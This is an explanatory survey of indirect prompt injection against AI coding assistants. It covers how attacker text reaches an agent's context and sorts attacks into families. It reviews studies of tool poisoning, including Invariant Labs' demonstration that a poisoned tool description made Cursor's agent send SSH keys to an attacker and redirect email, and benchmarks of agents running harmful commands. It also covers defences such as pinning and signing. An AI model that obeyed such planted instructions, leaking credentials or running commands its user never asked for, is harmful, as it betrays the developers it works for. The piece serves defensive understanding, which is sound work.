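# Indirect Prompt Injection in Code Generation and Coding Assistants: The Attack Families and How Each Places Its Payload

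## How does a coding assistant come to read an attacker's text?

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, uses a large language model to write, complete, review or change code for a developer. Training gives the model general skill but no knowledge of a particular team's project, so the assistant has to supply relevant material with each request, such as source files, project notes, search results and command output. All the text the model receives for one request is its context. The developer writes some of it, but much of the rest comes from colleagues, open-source contributors, package authors and strangers who filed bug reports.

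Indirect prompt injection exploits that mixture. An attacker puts text where an assistant is likely to pick it up, and the text steers the model during someone else's task. The part meant to change the model's behaviour is the payload, and the file, comment or field that holds it is the carrier. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and gave the first systematic description of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an application that retrieves outside text exposes its model to people who never use the application, whereas researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In the paper's tests, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, cut off users who typed certain adversarial prompts but let through the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

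### What goes into the context

*Understand context in AI agents*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, lists seven sources of context for the model: built-in system instructions, customisations, the user's message, the conversation so far, implicit context such as the file open in the editor, items the user attaches explicitly, and the output of tools. The editor assembles this context afresh each time it calls the model. One instruction from a developer can set off many calls, because a coding agent works in a loop. The model generates a request to read a file or run a command, the harness (the software around the model that provides its tools and permissions) carries out the request, and the result joins the context for the next step.

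When a coding assistant searches, it takes in more text than anyone chose to have it read. According to Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, Copilot runs several kinds of search, looks at the results and searches again until it has enough material. Every match from a text search enters the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. Copilot can also search GitHub repositories outside the developer's project, for example to look up how a library works.

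Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Unlike Copilot's semantic search, none of them finds code by comparing numerical representations of meaning. They rely on exact text search, code parsing and file names. Most also automatically load rule files, which are project files of standing instructions. Codex CLI combines every rule file from the project's root folder down to the current folder. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode add more when the agent opens a file in a subfolder, and OpenHands also loads rule files written for competing products. Some coding systems fetch worked examples or documents from a knowledge base outside the project, which is called retrieval-augmented code generation.

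### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a Claude Code session and gives representative sizes in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The developer types one sentence asking for a fix to a login error. The table takes its sizes and last column from this walk-through. The authorship column is an inference from how shared software projects accept changes.

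| Part of the context | Tokens | Who could have written it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | The vendor | Nothing |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 | The model, drawing on whatever it read then | Nothing |
| Environment details | 280 | The developer's machine | Nothing |
| Names of external tools, one-line descriptions of skills | 570 | Whoever published the tools and skills | Nothing |
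| Personal instructions | 320 | The developer | Nothing |
| Project instructions | 1,800 | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted | Nothing |
| The request | 45 | The developer | All of it |
| Four source files | 6,900 | Past contributors, and the authors of any code they copied | One line per file |
| Two rule files that load alongside them | 670 | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted | A one-line notice |
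| Search results | 600 | The author of any matching file | That the search ran |
| Output of the test run | 1,200 | Authors of the tests and of the packages they load | A short summary |

(A skill is a reusable folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Only its description is present at the start.)

The context holds about 7,850 tokens before the developer types anything. By the time the model explains the bug, just before it edits the code and runs the tests, the context holds roughly 16,000, and the developer's sentence makes up less than 0.3 per cent of them. The terminal shows that the agent has read the login file but doesn't display the file's 2,400 tokens. A list of recent commits also enters the context with the system prompt, and contributors write commit messages too.

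In a private project with two careful developers, most of the text a coding assistant reads comes from those two people and the packages they use, but in a popular open-source project it comes from many people. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do. Attackers in the lowest rank need only the ability to post an issue, propose a change or publish a web page, and those in the next rank can also publish tools and skills.

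An attacker's text can persist beyond the step that brought it in. When a long session approaches its context limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it then re-reads up to five files it had read or edited earlier, choosing the most recently modified. It also reloads the main project instructions from disk. A payload in one of those files would re-enter the context.

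### Why the model cannot reliably tell instruction from data

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, offer a compact way to state the problem. They split the context into a region *D*, which the developer wrote, and an untrusted region *U*, which holds imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, dependency code and the output of other tools. The assistant then draws its output *y* from a model π conditioned on both regions together:

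*y* ~ π( · | *D* ∪ *U* )

A correct assistant would follow directions found in *D* and treat everything in *U* as material to reason about. To do that, it needs provenance, a record of who wrote each piece of context and how far to trust that author. The union of the two regions discards this record, so an instruction in *U* reaches the model with the same standing as one in *D* unless something outside the model distinguishes them. The developer's request is honest and broad ("finish this file"), so the model can treat the attacker's instructions as part of what the developer asked for.

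The split is less clear in a real repository than in theory. A rule file is meant to give the assistant instructions, so products treat it like part of *D*, but any contributor can edit it by getting a change accepted.

Conventional software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data can never act as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt.

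Vendors do try to show the model where text comes from. Chat models receive text in labelled sections, called roles, which mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Some harnesses add further labels. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands wraps text from the repository in markers that label it as untrusted, and that Mistral Vibe's prompt ranks seven sources of instruction, with external data at the bottom. These measures restore some information about the text's origin, but whether they work depends on how much the labels influence the model's behavior.

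Models appear to give role labels less weight than the design assumes. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, placed identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from a model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Yet in ordinary conversations, they classified text that sounded like a user's as a user's, even when it carried a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. Labels clearly have some effect, but they are a poor basis for security because text written in the right style can override them.

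Separation can also be measured from a model's behavior. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test with 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a piece of data, and adds an unrelated instruction to one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data. Researchers can raise these scores, but higher scores do not guarantee separation. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser, called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering, as Fortune (2025) reported.

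### From insecure suggestions to unauthorised actions

What an attacker can gain from this weakness depends on what the assistant can do. Maloyan and Namiot divide the history of coding assistants into three generations: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat assistants from 2022 to 2024, and agents since then. Completion tools proposed the next few lines, chat assistants answered questions and wrote longer pieces of code, and agents open files, run shell commands, browse the web and call external services.

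Completion tools could already be attacked through their context, a route Maloyan and Namiot leave out when they limit the attack surface of these tools to poisoned training data and manipulated output. Greshake and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which collected snippets from recently visited files to inform its suggestions. They placed instructions in a comment inside a package, and once a developer had that package open in the editor, the comment could affect what Copilot proposed. The effect was "very sensitive to context" and weakened considerably inside larger applications. Copilot's rules for selecting snippets were proprietary, so the researchers could not determine how well the attack would work in everyday use. They conceded that a malicious package can run code on the developer's machine anyway, but the comment added a channel that automated tests could not detect.

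With a completion tool, the worst outcome was a bad suggestion, which the developer still had to accept. Every later generation of assistant can still cause this first kind of harm, insecure code. Munir and colleagues describe the result as a lasting weakness in the victim's codebase, of a type listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The assistant returns code as requested, without running a forbidden command or setting off an alarm, so the remaining protection is for a reviewer or scanner to notice the flaw before release.

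Agents introduced the risk of unauthorised action, in which the assistant does something its user never requested, such as uploading credentials or changing its own settings. The damage can occur during the session, before anyone reviews anything. But each action has to pass through the harness, which can refuse it or ask the user first. Gemini CLI, for example, has four modes: one permits only reading, one asks about each operation, one approves edits but still asks about shell commands, and one approves everything. The same payload and model may therefore produce only a permission prompt in one mode but a stolen file in another.

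Agents also enlarge *U* as they work, because each command output and fetched page goes back into the context, where it can influence the next command. A completion tool gave an attacker one chance to affect one suggestion, while an agent may read outside text dozens of times in a single task.

### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal as the study defines it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates can be used to rank attacks by danger only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaking, in which users try to get past a model's refusals, but the argument applies to attack success rates in general.

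One attack method can outscore another just because it gets more tries. A paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined reported 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but it had generated 392 responses per goal for its own method and scored the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 1 per cent chance repeated 392 times becomes a 98 per cent chance. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent undisguised requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and at least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge.

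Judges make mistakes too, whether they are people, programs or other models. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two equally vulnerable systems, both with a true rate of 50 per cent. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each of them reports 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, simply because it errs in different directions on their outputs.

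Data theft and insecure code call for different criteria for a successful attack. Ye and colleagues count a success when an agent uploads a local file of secrets to a remote server, which hardly ever happens by accident. Munir and colleagues count one when a set of detectors finds any weakness of medium or higher severity in the generated code, even if it differs from the one the planted instruction requested. But models also write insecure code without an attack. Munir and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues that found weaknesses in roughly 40 per cent of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios. A rate of insecure code therefore means little without the rate for the same tasks with no payload. Munir and colleagues report a harmless condition, but it uses different and less security-sensitive tasks, so the gap between the two conditions combines the effects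 of the instruction and the task.

Studies also begin measuring at different points in the attack. Munir and colleagues start with the payload already in the context and state that they do not measure the whole path to a victim. The chance of completing that path is the product of the chances that the payload enters the context, that the model then follows it, and that the result survives permission checks or code review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payload enters one session in a hundred, the model follows it in 80 per cent of those, and reviewers miss half of the resulting flaws. The attack then succeeds in 0.4 per cent of sessions. Studies of this attack could correctly report either 80 per cent or 0.4 per cent, depending on how much of the path they measure.

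## How are the attack families told apart?

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found more than a dozen taxonomies of prompt injection that sort attacks by incompatible criteria, such as how the text arrives, what it does to the victim or how the attacker produced it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, divides 37 attack papers by whether the attacker wrote the payload using rules of thumb or had an algorithm optimise it. That division reflects the attacker's effort, but it doesn't help a defender decide which file to inspect.

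Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the wording gets a model to treat the text as an instruction. They derive six mechanisms and deliberately leave out how the text reaches the model. They regard a poisoned tool description as a familiar technique in a new place. This classification suits people who train models to resist injection, but a team protecting a repository also needs to know where the text can sit and who can put it there.

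### Delivery, form and spread

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot published a classification scheme specifically for attacks on coding assistants. It describes each attack by how it reaches the model, what form it takes, and whether it persists or spreads.

Delivery can be direct (the attacker types the prompt), indirect or protocol-level. Maloyan and Namiot subdivide indirect delivery by source into repository material (rule files, code comments, issues and pull requests), documentation (READMEs, reference pages and package manifests) and web pages. Protocol-level attacks exploit the connection between an agent and its tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. A tool's publisher might put instructions in its description, change the tool after the user approves it, or give a malicious tool a name close to that of a trusted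 one.

An attack can take a text-based, semantic or multimodal form. Text-based attacks use natural-language instructions, which are sometimes encoded. Semantic attacks work through meaning, and include implied instructions and changes to source code that don't alter the program's behaviour. Multimodal attacks put the instruction in an image, an audio recording or a video.

Attacks also differ in how they spread. A single-shot attack ends with one interaction. A persistent attack leaves something behind, such as an altered setting or a false entry in the agent's memory, and a viral attack copies itself to other repositories, packages or agents. A malicious rule file that gets an agent to loosen its own permissions would count as indirect, text-based and persistent.

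Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that their categories overlap. They intend the categories to describe components of an attack, so one attack can have several labels. Some of the distinctions are still hard to apply. They class poisoned tool descriptions as semantic because these work through meaning, but an ordinary-language instruction in a rule file also works through meaning. Their repository category groups rule files with issues, although an attacker needs only an account to open an issue but must get a change accepted to edit a project's rule file. They also place tool descriptions under delivery but behaviour-preserving code changes under form, which makes the two hard to compare.

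The paper's vocabulary is more useful than its numbers. Its abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction gives 31 and 12. In the abstract, 85 per cent is the success rate that adaptive attacks exceed against leading defences, but later it is the share of attacks in one benchmark that compromise at least one product. A results table lists one defence that adaptive attacks beat 78 per cent of the time, but the discussion of related work puts the rate above 90 per cent for every defence in the same evaluation. Maloyan and Namiot took these results from other publications and did not repeat the experiments, so success rates are better taken from the original studies.

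### Why the text alone is not enough

The same sentence can be an attack in one session and a legitimate request in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user wanted a summary, but follow it if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The paper therefore classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system's own rules, along nine dimensions with two categories each.

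Their source label records whether the system's policy treats a source as trusted. This matters for coding assistants because some defences limit what untrusted content can make an agent do. Such a defence can restrain an instruction in a stranger's issue, but not the same instruction in a rule file if the product trusts rule files.

Chang and colleagues also separate two properties that people tend to conflate when they call text "hidden", which are whether the user's normal view shows it and whether a person could understand it once it was in view. A comment in a web page's source code doesn't appear on the rendered page, but anyone who opens the source can read it. An encoded string may be in plain sight and mean nothing to a reviewer. Showing reviewers the raw text lets them see the comment, but it doesn't help them understand the encoded string.

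Attacks also differ in whether they change the agent itself, for example by writing to its long-term memory. A rule from an untrusted document may return from memory in a later session as trusted guidance, and a defence that checked only the original source would then miss it. Test sets cover this variety unevenly. When Chang and colleagues pooled nine benchmarks, 13 per cent of the possible pairings of categories had no test case.

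*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) classifies hidden text on GitHub by its victim, because a project may legitimately leave instructions for its own agents.

### Six families, from open instructions to none

Someone defending a codebase can usefully order the attacks from those whose payloads state an instruction to those whose payloads contain none. Attacks later in this order give a filter or reviewer less to recognise. For example, a tool description that contains an instruction unrelated to the tool looks suspicious, while a renamed variable looks like routine tidying.

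| Family | Carrier | Who can write it | Does it hold an instruction? | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Tool descriptions, package manifests | Publishers of tools and packages | Yes, presented as documentation | Unauthorised action, such as data theft |
| Rule files and skills | Standing project instructions, skill folders | Contributors whose changes the project accepts; publishers of skills | Yes, in a place meant for instructions | Unauthorised commands, data theft |
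| Hidden text in project discussions | Issues, pull requests, replies; also READMEs | Anyone with an account; for READMEs, the maintainers | Yes, but the web page does not display it | Leaked secrets, manipulated triage or review |
| Retrieved knowledge | Examples and documents in a knowledge base | Anyone who can add to the sources the knowledge base draws on | Not always: an insecure example may be enough | Insecure code |
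| Comments | Comments in project files, packages and pasted snippets | Contributors, package authors, people who post code online | Often, though the program never runs it | Insecure code |
| Semantics-preserving changes | Working source code | Contributors and authors of code the project uses | No | Insecure or faulty code |

The table's order is approximate. A planted comment can state its instruction as plainly as a rule file does, and the comments that Munir and colleagues tested did so. Comments come late in the table because they sit inside source files, where a reader expects remarks about the code, and because they can also mislead a model by describing the code falsely, without giving an instruction. Retrieved knowledge can also work either way, since an attacker could plant an instruction or just a bad example for the model to copy.

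The usual harm varies with how explicit the instruction is. Attacks that aim at a specific action, such as uploading a particular file, mostly need an explicit payload. Insecure code takes much less steering because models write some of it anyway, so a poor example or a small change in the surrounding code may be enough to make the next completion insecure. This is only a tendency, since a rule file can also explicitly ask for insecure code.

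An attack's victims depend on whose agents read the carrier, not only on who can write to it. Nakibly and Babo point out that maintainers write a project's README while visitors' agents read it, so an attack there usually harms people outside the project. By contrast, outsiders write issues and pull requests that the maintainers' own agents read, and those agents often hold credentials for the repository.

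### Similar attacks that do not work through the context

In all six families, the attacker's material has to enter the model's context and change what the model generates. Other attacks on the same products cause similar damage without that step, and they need different fixes. For example, training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't fix a bug in the program that launches the model.

**Poisoned training data** changes the model before anyone uses it. The attacker plants examples in the training data, and the model learns to write insecure code in situations the attacker chose. Munir and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which acts through the model's learned parameters, from context injection, which acts through text the model reads during a task. Removing a planted comment from the context ends an injection, but a poisoned model keeps its flaw in every project that uses it. The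 text that carries the payload can look the same in both attacks. TrojanPuzzle, a 2024 poisoning attack that Munir and colleagues cite, placed its payload in docstrings, the descriptive text that programmers attach to functions, where an injected comment could also appear.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the line differently. It lists backdoors from fine-tuning, a later round of training, as one way for an injection to persist, alongside poisoned memory and agent configuration files. This grouping makes sense for tracing how long an attacker's influence lasts, but it is less helpful for choosing a defence, because inspecting the context won't reveal a backdoor in the model's parameters.

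**Malware that runs when installed** works without a model reading it. Munir and colleagues mention a 2020 catalogue of 174 malicious packages used in attacks on the public registries npm, PyPI and RubyGems before coding agents existed. An agent can still install such a package, so an incident may combine prompt injection with ordinary malware. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, retells a report by the security firm Mandiant about an intrusion at a software company. An attacker took over an active assistant session, the assistant recommended a poisoned package, and the package stole credentials once it was on the machine. The attacker then released a worm that reached roughly 100 internal repositories. The attacker may have used injected text to steer the assistant, though Trent's second-hand account leaves this unclear. The theft and the worm were ordinary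 malware.

Trent also describes related malware that adds entries to the settings of Claude Code or VS Code so that the malware runs when a session starts or a folder opens. Like a malicious rule file, these entries sit in configuration that loads automatically. But a rule file works only if the model follows it, while the harness or editor executes a command in its settings directly.

**The Git configuration flaws** that Manifold Security published in September 2026 involve no persuasion either. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, has a performance setting that names a command for finding changed files. Coding agents call Git in the background at startup to learn which files have changed, and if the repository's own configuration sets that command, Git runs it. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports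 that Manifold found eight such flaws in seven command-line agents. The command ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In the agent goose, it ran before the program had contacted a model. Manifold wrote that the vulnerability "is not in the model, or in anything new", and similar flaws were fixed in Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors years earlier.

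The attack works only if the victim receives the repository as files, for instance in an archive or through a shared drive, because an ordinary clone does not copy the sender's Git configuration. Fixes had shipped for goose, Cursor and one path in Claude Code, but four of the eight flaws still worked when Manifold retested on 1 September: those in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, and another path in Claude Code. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git check before the user had agreed to trust a folder, but Manifold found that a version from June 2026 again ran it before the user agreed. In *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, Heaton (2026) noted on 9 September that no source had reported anyone exploiting the flaws, and recommended updating the agents, switching the setting off globally and cloning repositories where possible.

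**Plugin4Shell**, also from September 2026, attacks the way agents install plugins. Marketplaces review a plugin and then pin it to one version of its code, specified by a 40-character identifier. *Plugin4Shell*, the disclosure by AIR, the security company that found the flaw, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked for the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so a harmless plugin already on a developer's machine could change without the developer doing anything.

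AIR calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with its own earlier report of 925 skills hijacked through the repositories behind them. AIR also sells protection for plugins, so its description of the problem's scale warrants some caution. The vendors' responses at least confirm that the flaw was real. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their agents, Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot, and Google would leave Gemini CLI unpatched because it was retiring the product. The fix is one extra installer check that compares the code on disk with the pinned version and stops the installation if they differ.

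## How can metadata carry instructions to the model?

Before a developer types anything, a coding agent's prompt contains metadata written by the publishers of its tools and skills. This metadata describes what each tool or skill does so that the model can choose among them. Anyone who publishes a tool therefore writes part of the prompt for every user who installs it, and that text can influence the model even if the agent never runs the tool.

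### Which fields arrive before the task

Under MCP, the agent's client asks each connected server for a list of its tools. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the arguments the tool accepts. The client usually puts these entries into the context. Products differ in how much they load in advance. The Claude Code session traced earlier, for example, began with only the names of external tools.

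*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a skill into three levels. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt. If the model judges that a skill fits the request, it reads the skill's main instruction file. It opens supporting files or runs scripts only when those instructions call for them, and it sees a script's output but not its source code. This design saves space, but it makes the description important for security, because the skill's author writes the text that the model uses to decide whether to load the rest. A dishonest author could put an instruction in the description itself or use the description to lead the model to a malicious instruction file.

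Package manifests, such as package.json and pyproject.toml, record a project's name, description and dependencies. Maloyan and Namiot class them as documentation, which fits because an agent reads a manifest when a task calls for it, such as installing a dependency or repairing a build. A payload in a manifest therefore reaches the model only during such a task.

### Why these fields suit an attacker

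Once a user connects a malicious server, a client that loads full descriptions puts the payload into the context of every session. The attacker still has to get the server installed, or take over one that people already use.

Tool descriptions are also supposed to guide the model. Legitimate ones may include instructions on when to use a tool or what to do before calling it, so a filter can't simply reject every description that contains instructions.

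Users seldom read a tool's full description. Many clients show them only its name or a short summary and give the full text only to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets publishers attach labels, called annotations, that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. But in March 2026 the MCP project's blog pointed out that an untrusted server can supply false annotations, and that no client displayed annotations in approval prompts. Most clients treated installation as sufficient evidence that a server could be trusted.

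### The first demonstrations

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning. Its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) describes two experiments with Cursor. In one, the company put hidden instructions in the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers. When Cursor's agent used the tool, it also read the user's private SSH keys and a configuration file that often holds credentials for other servers, and sent both to the malicious server as an argument of the call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog left out most of the argument, so the user could not see the keys being sent.

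The other experiment connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered addition. The malicious tool's description changed how the agent used the trusted email tool, so the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it works because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together and nothing limits a description to affecting its own tool. Blocking calls to the malicious tool would not have helped, since the agent never needed to call it.

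These experiments showed that the attack was possible in a popular product but gave no success rate. Invariant Labs sold security software for agents and recommended it in the same post.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the attack across 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list of real tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because it would be easier to notice. They excluded invalid responses from the total.

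The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5 per cent, ranging from 5.1 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of a message, succeeded more often (46.7 per cent) than attacks that made the model take a separate action (26.7 or 36.7 per cent, depending on how the attack was triggered). These attacks may have succeeded more often because the altered action still looks like what the user asked for.

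Models almost never detected the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the planted text, and in 18.9 per cent of failures the model called the poisoned tool directly. A low attack success rate in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect tool poisoning.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results support this for reasoning, since all four Qwen3 models they tested with reasoning on and off were far more vulnerable with it on. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent. The evidence on size is mixed because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion one was less vulnerable than the 32-billion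 one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current products.

The benchmark paper's abstract lists 10 risk categories, but its introduction lists 11. The three attack types add up to 1,497 cases, although the paper gives a total of 1,348. The benchmark uses real servers, but it scores the call a model generates, before any permission check.

Wang and colleagues also took payloads from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attack arrives in a tool's output, and moved them into tool descriptions. The success rate on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.1 per cent with reasoning and zero without it. The researchers suggest that a tool's output gets more of the model's attention because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many. Defenders therefore can't infer much about a model's resistance to poisoned descriptions from its resistance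 to injected tool output, or vice versa, and need to measure each separately.

### Does the attack depend on what the user asks?

Many earlier attacks needed a suitable request. Redirecting an email, for example, requires a user who wants to send one. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*, set out to show that a poisoned description could work regardless of the request. Suppose an agent has a system prompt *P* and a set of tools *T*, and the attacker adds a malicious tool *t*. The agent's tools are then

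*T*′ = *T* ∪ {*t*}.

Xie and colleagues call an attack query-agnostic if an agent with system prompt *P* and tool descriptions *T*′ carries out the attacker's chosen action for any user request *Q*. Only *Q* changes between requests, so an attack that depends only on *P* and *T*′ could in principle work every time.

The researchers tested this attack on simulations of five coding agents: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and Trae. Each simulation combined the product's leaked internal prompt and tool definitions with the model Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker's goal was to make the agent run a harmful command. Software refined the malicious descriptions using a few sample requests, and the researchers then tried 10 commands with 10 requests each. They used TIP, an earlier attack with handwritten descriptions, as the baseline for comparison.

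| Simulated agent | Refined with 2 sample requests | Refined with 8 sample requests | TIP baseline | Refined with 2 sample requests, internal prompt unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 93% | 92% | 38% | 6% |
| Copilot | 70% | 85% | 78% | 34% |
| Cline | 71% | 95% | 35% | 61% |
| Trae | 73% | 89% | 78% | 1% |
| Windsurf | 43% | 73% | 20% | 0% |
| Average | 70% | 87% | 50% | 20% |

The last column shows how much the attack depended on knowing the agent's internal prompt. Vendors can't count on keeping that prompt secret as a defence, because the average was 71 per cent with similar prompts that were already public, about the same as with the exact ones.

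Xie and colleagues also tested the descriptions on the real products, where the average success rate was 50 per cent. Trae was the most vulnerable at 72 per cent, with Cursor at 63 and Copilot at 41. TIP's success rate was only 2 per cent, but the comparison excluded a more effective version of TIP because that version depends on the user's request. In the simulations, Xie and colleagues judged only an agent's first response and ran no tools, so they omitted permission checks that might stop a command. They attribute the lower rates on real products partly to the vendors' defences.

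These results support, within limits, the claim that an attack need not depend on the question. The requests came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with general chatbots, so the results may not hold in a long coding session, where the model has much more text to attend to. The attack also depended heavily on the model. With the same descriptions but GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of Claude, the average fell to 26 per cent. The figure was 95 per cent for Cline with GPT-5 and about zero for Copilot with any of the three.

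Xie and colleagues tested a detector that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold at the median perplexity of genuine tool descriptions, and the detector missed every malicious one. The malicious descriptions were much more fluent, with an average perplexity of 59 against 1,423 for the genuine ones. Tool documentation is full of terse fragments and technical names, so high perplexity is a poor sign of an attack here.

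Both *MCPTox* and *QueryIPI* measured tool descriptions, and their success rates shouldn't be carried over to package manifests or the descriptions of skills.

### When a description changes after approval

Reading a tool's description before approving it protects a user only until the publisher changes the description. In what security researchers call a rug pull, the publisher keeps a server harmless until people trust it, then replaces the description or the code behind it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported in March that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Skills have a similar weakness. According to Li and colleagues, a user approves a skill's identity rather than a particular version of its content, so an altered skill keeps the original's permission.

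In September, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026, *SchemaCaps*) examined how eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners respond when an approved tool begins to accept new arguments or a wider range of values. Six did not ask the user to approve the tool again, and the researchers could not determine what the other two, Cursor and Claude Desktop, did. The test did not change the tool's description, but VS Code and Claude Code tie approval to the tool's name, so approval would probably also remain valid if only the description changed.

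The simplest remedy is pinning. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved definition, and asks the user to approve the definition again if the hash changes. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in 2025, and its scanner mcp-scan pinned descriptions through version 0.4.5 but dropped the feature in the next version. Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, can detect changed definitions, but developers must turn that check on.

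Signing adds proof of who published a definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the publisher use a private key to sign the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions. The client checks the signature against the publisher's public key and keeps a hash of what the user approved. Any later change requires a new signed version and a new approval. This would stop an impostor from impersonating a trusted tool and a publisher from changing a description unnoticed.

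Neither measure shows that a description is harmless. A dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned description, and a client can pin it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published a piece of software, not what the software does. The server's code can also change while the definition stays the same. In Ameur and colleagues' staged tests, such a change defeated every approval rule they compared, including strict pinning. A pin is also useless if the client never checks it, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed.

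Pinning also requires users to approve many changes. Ameur and colleagues compared successive versions of 39 MCP servers across 604 releases from January 2025 to September 2026. Pinning every definition in full would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, or about three and a half per update. The official servers averaged one approval every three updates, while popular third-party servers averaged eight per update. Users who face that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

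Their own rule requires approval only when a new schema might give the agent more authority, which cuts the number of approvals from 2,004 under full pinning to 645. Part of that reduction comes from ignoring descriptions. Of the 2,004 approvals, 807 concerned changes to a description or title alone, and a poisoned description could arrive in such a change. The rule addresses a different problem, so a client that adopted it would still need another check on the text the model reads.

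Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that signing needs secure key management, approval screens that people can understand, and adoption by both publishers and clients. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not yet standardised signing. The project's announcement of its July 2026 specification covers stricter authorisation checks and tool lists that clients can store for reuse, but not signing or pinning of tool definitions.

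## How do rule files and skills take over agentic editors?

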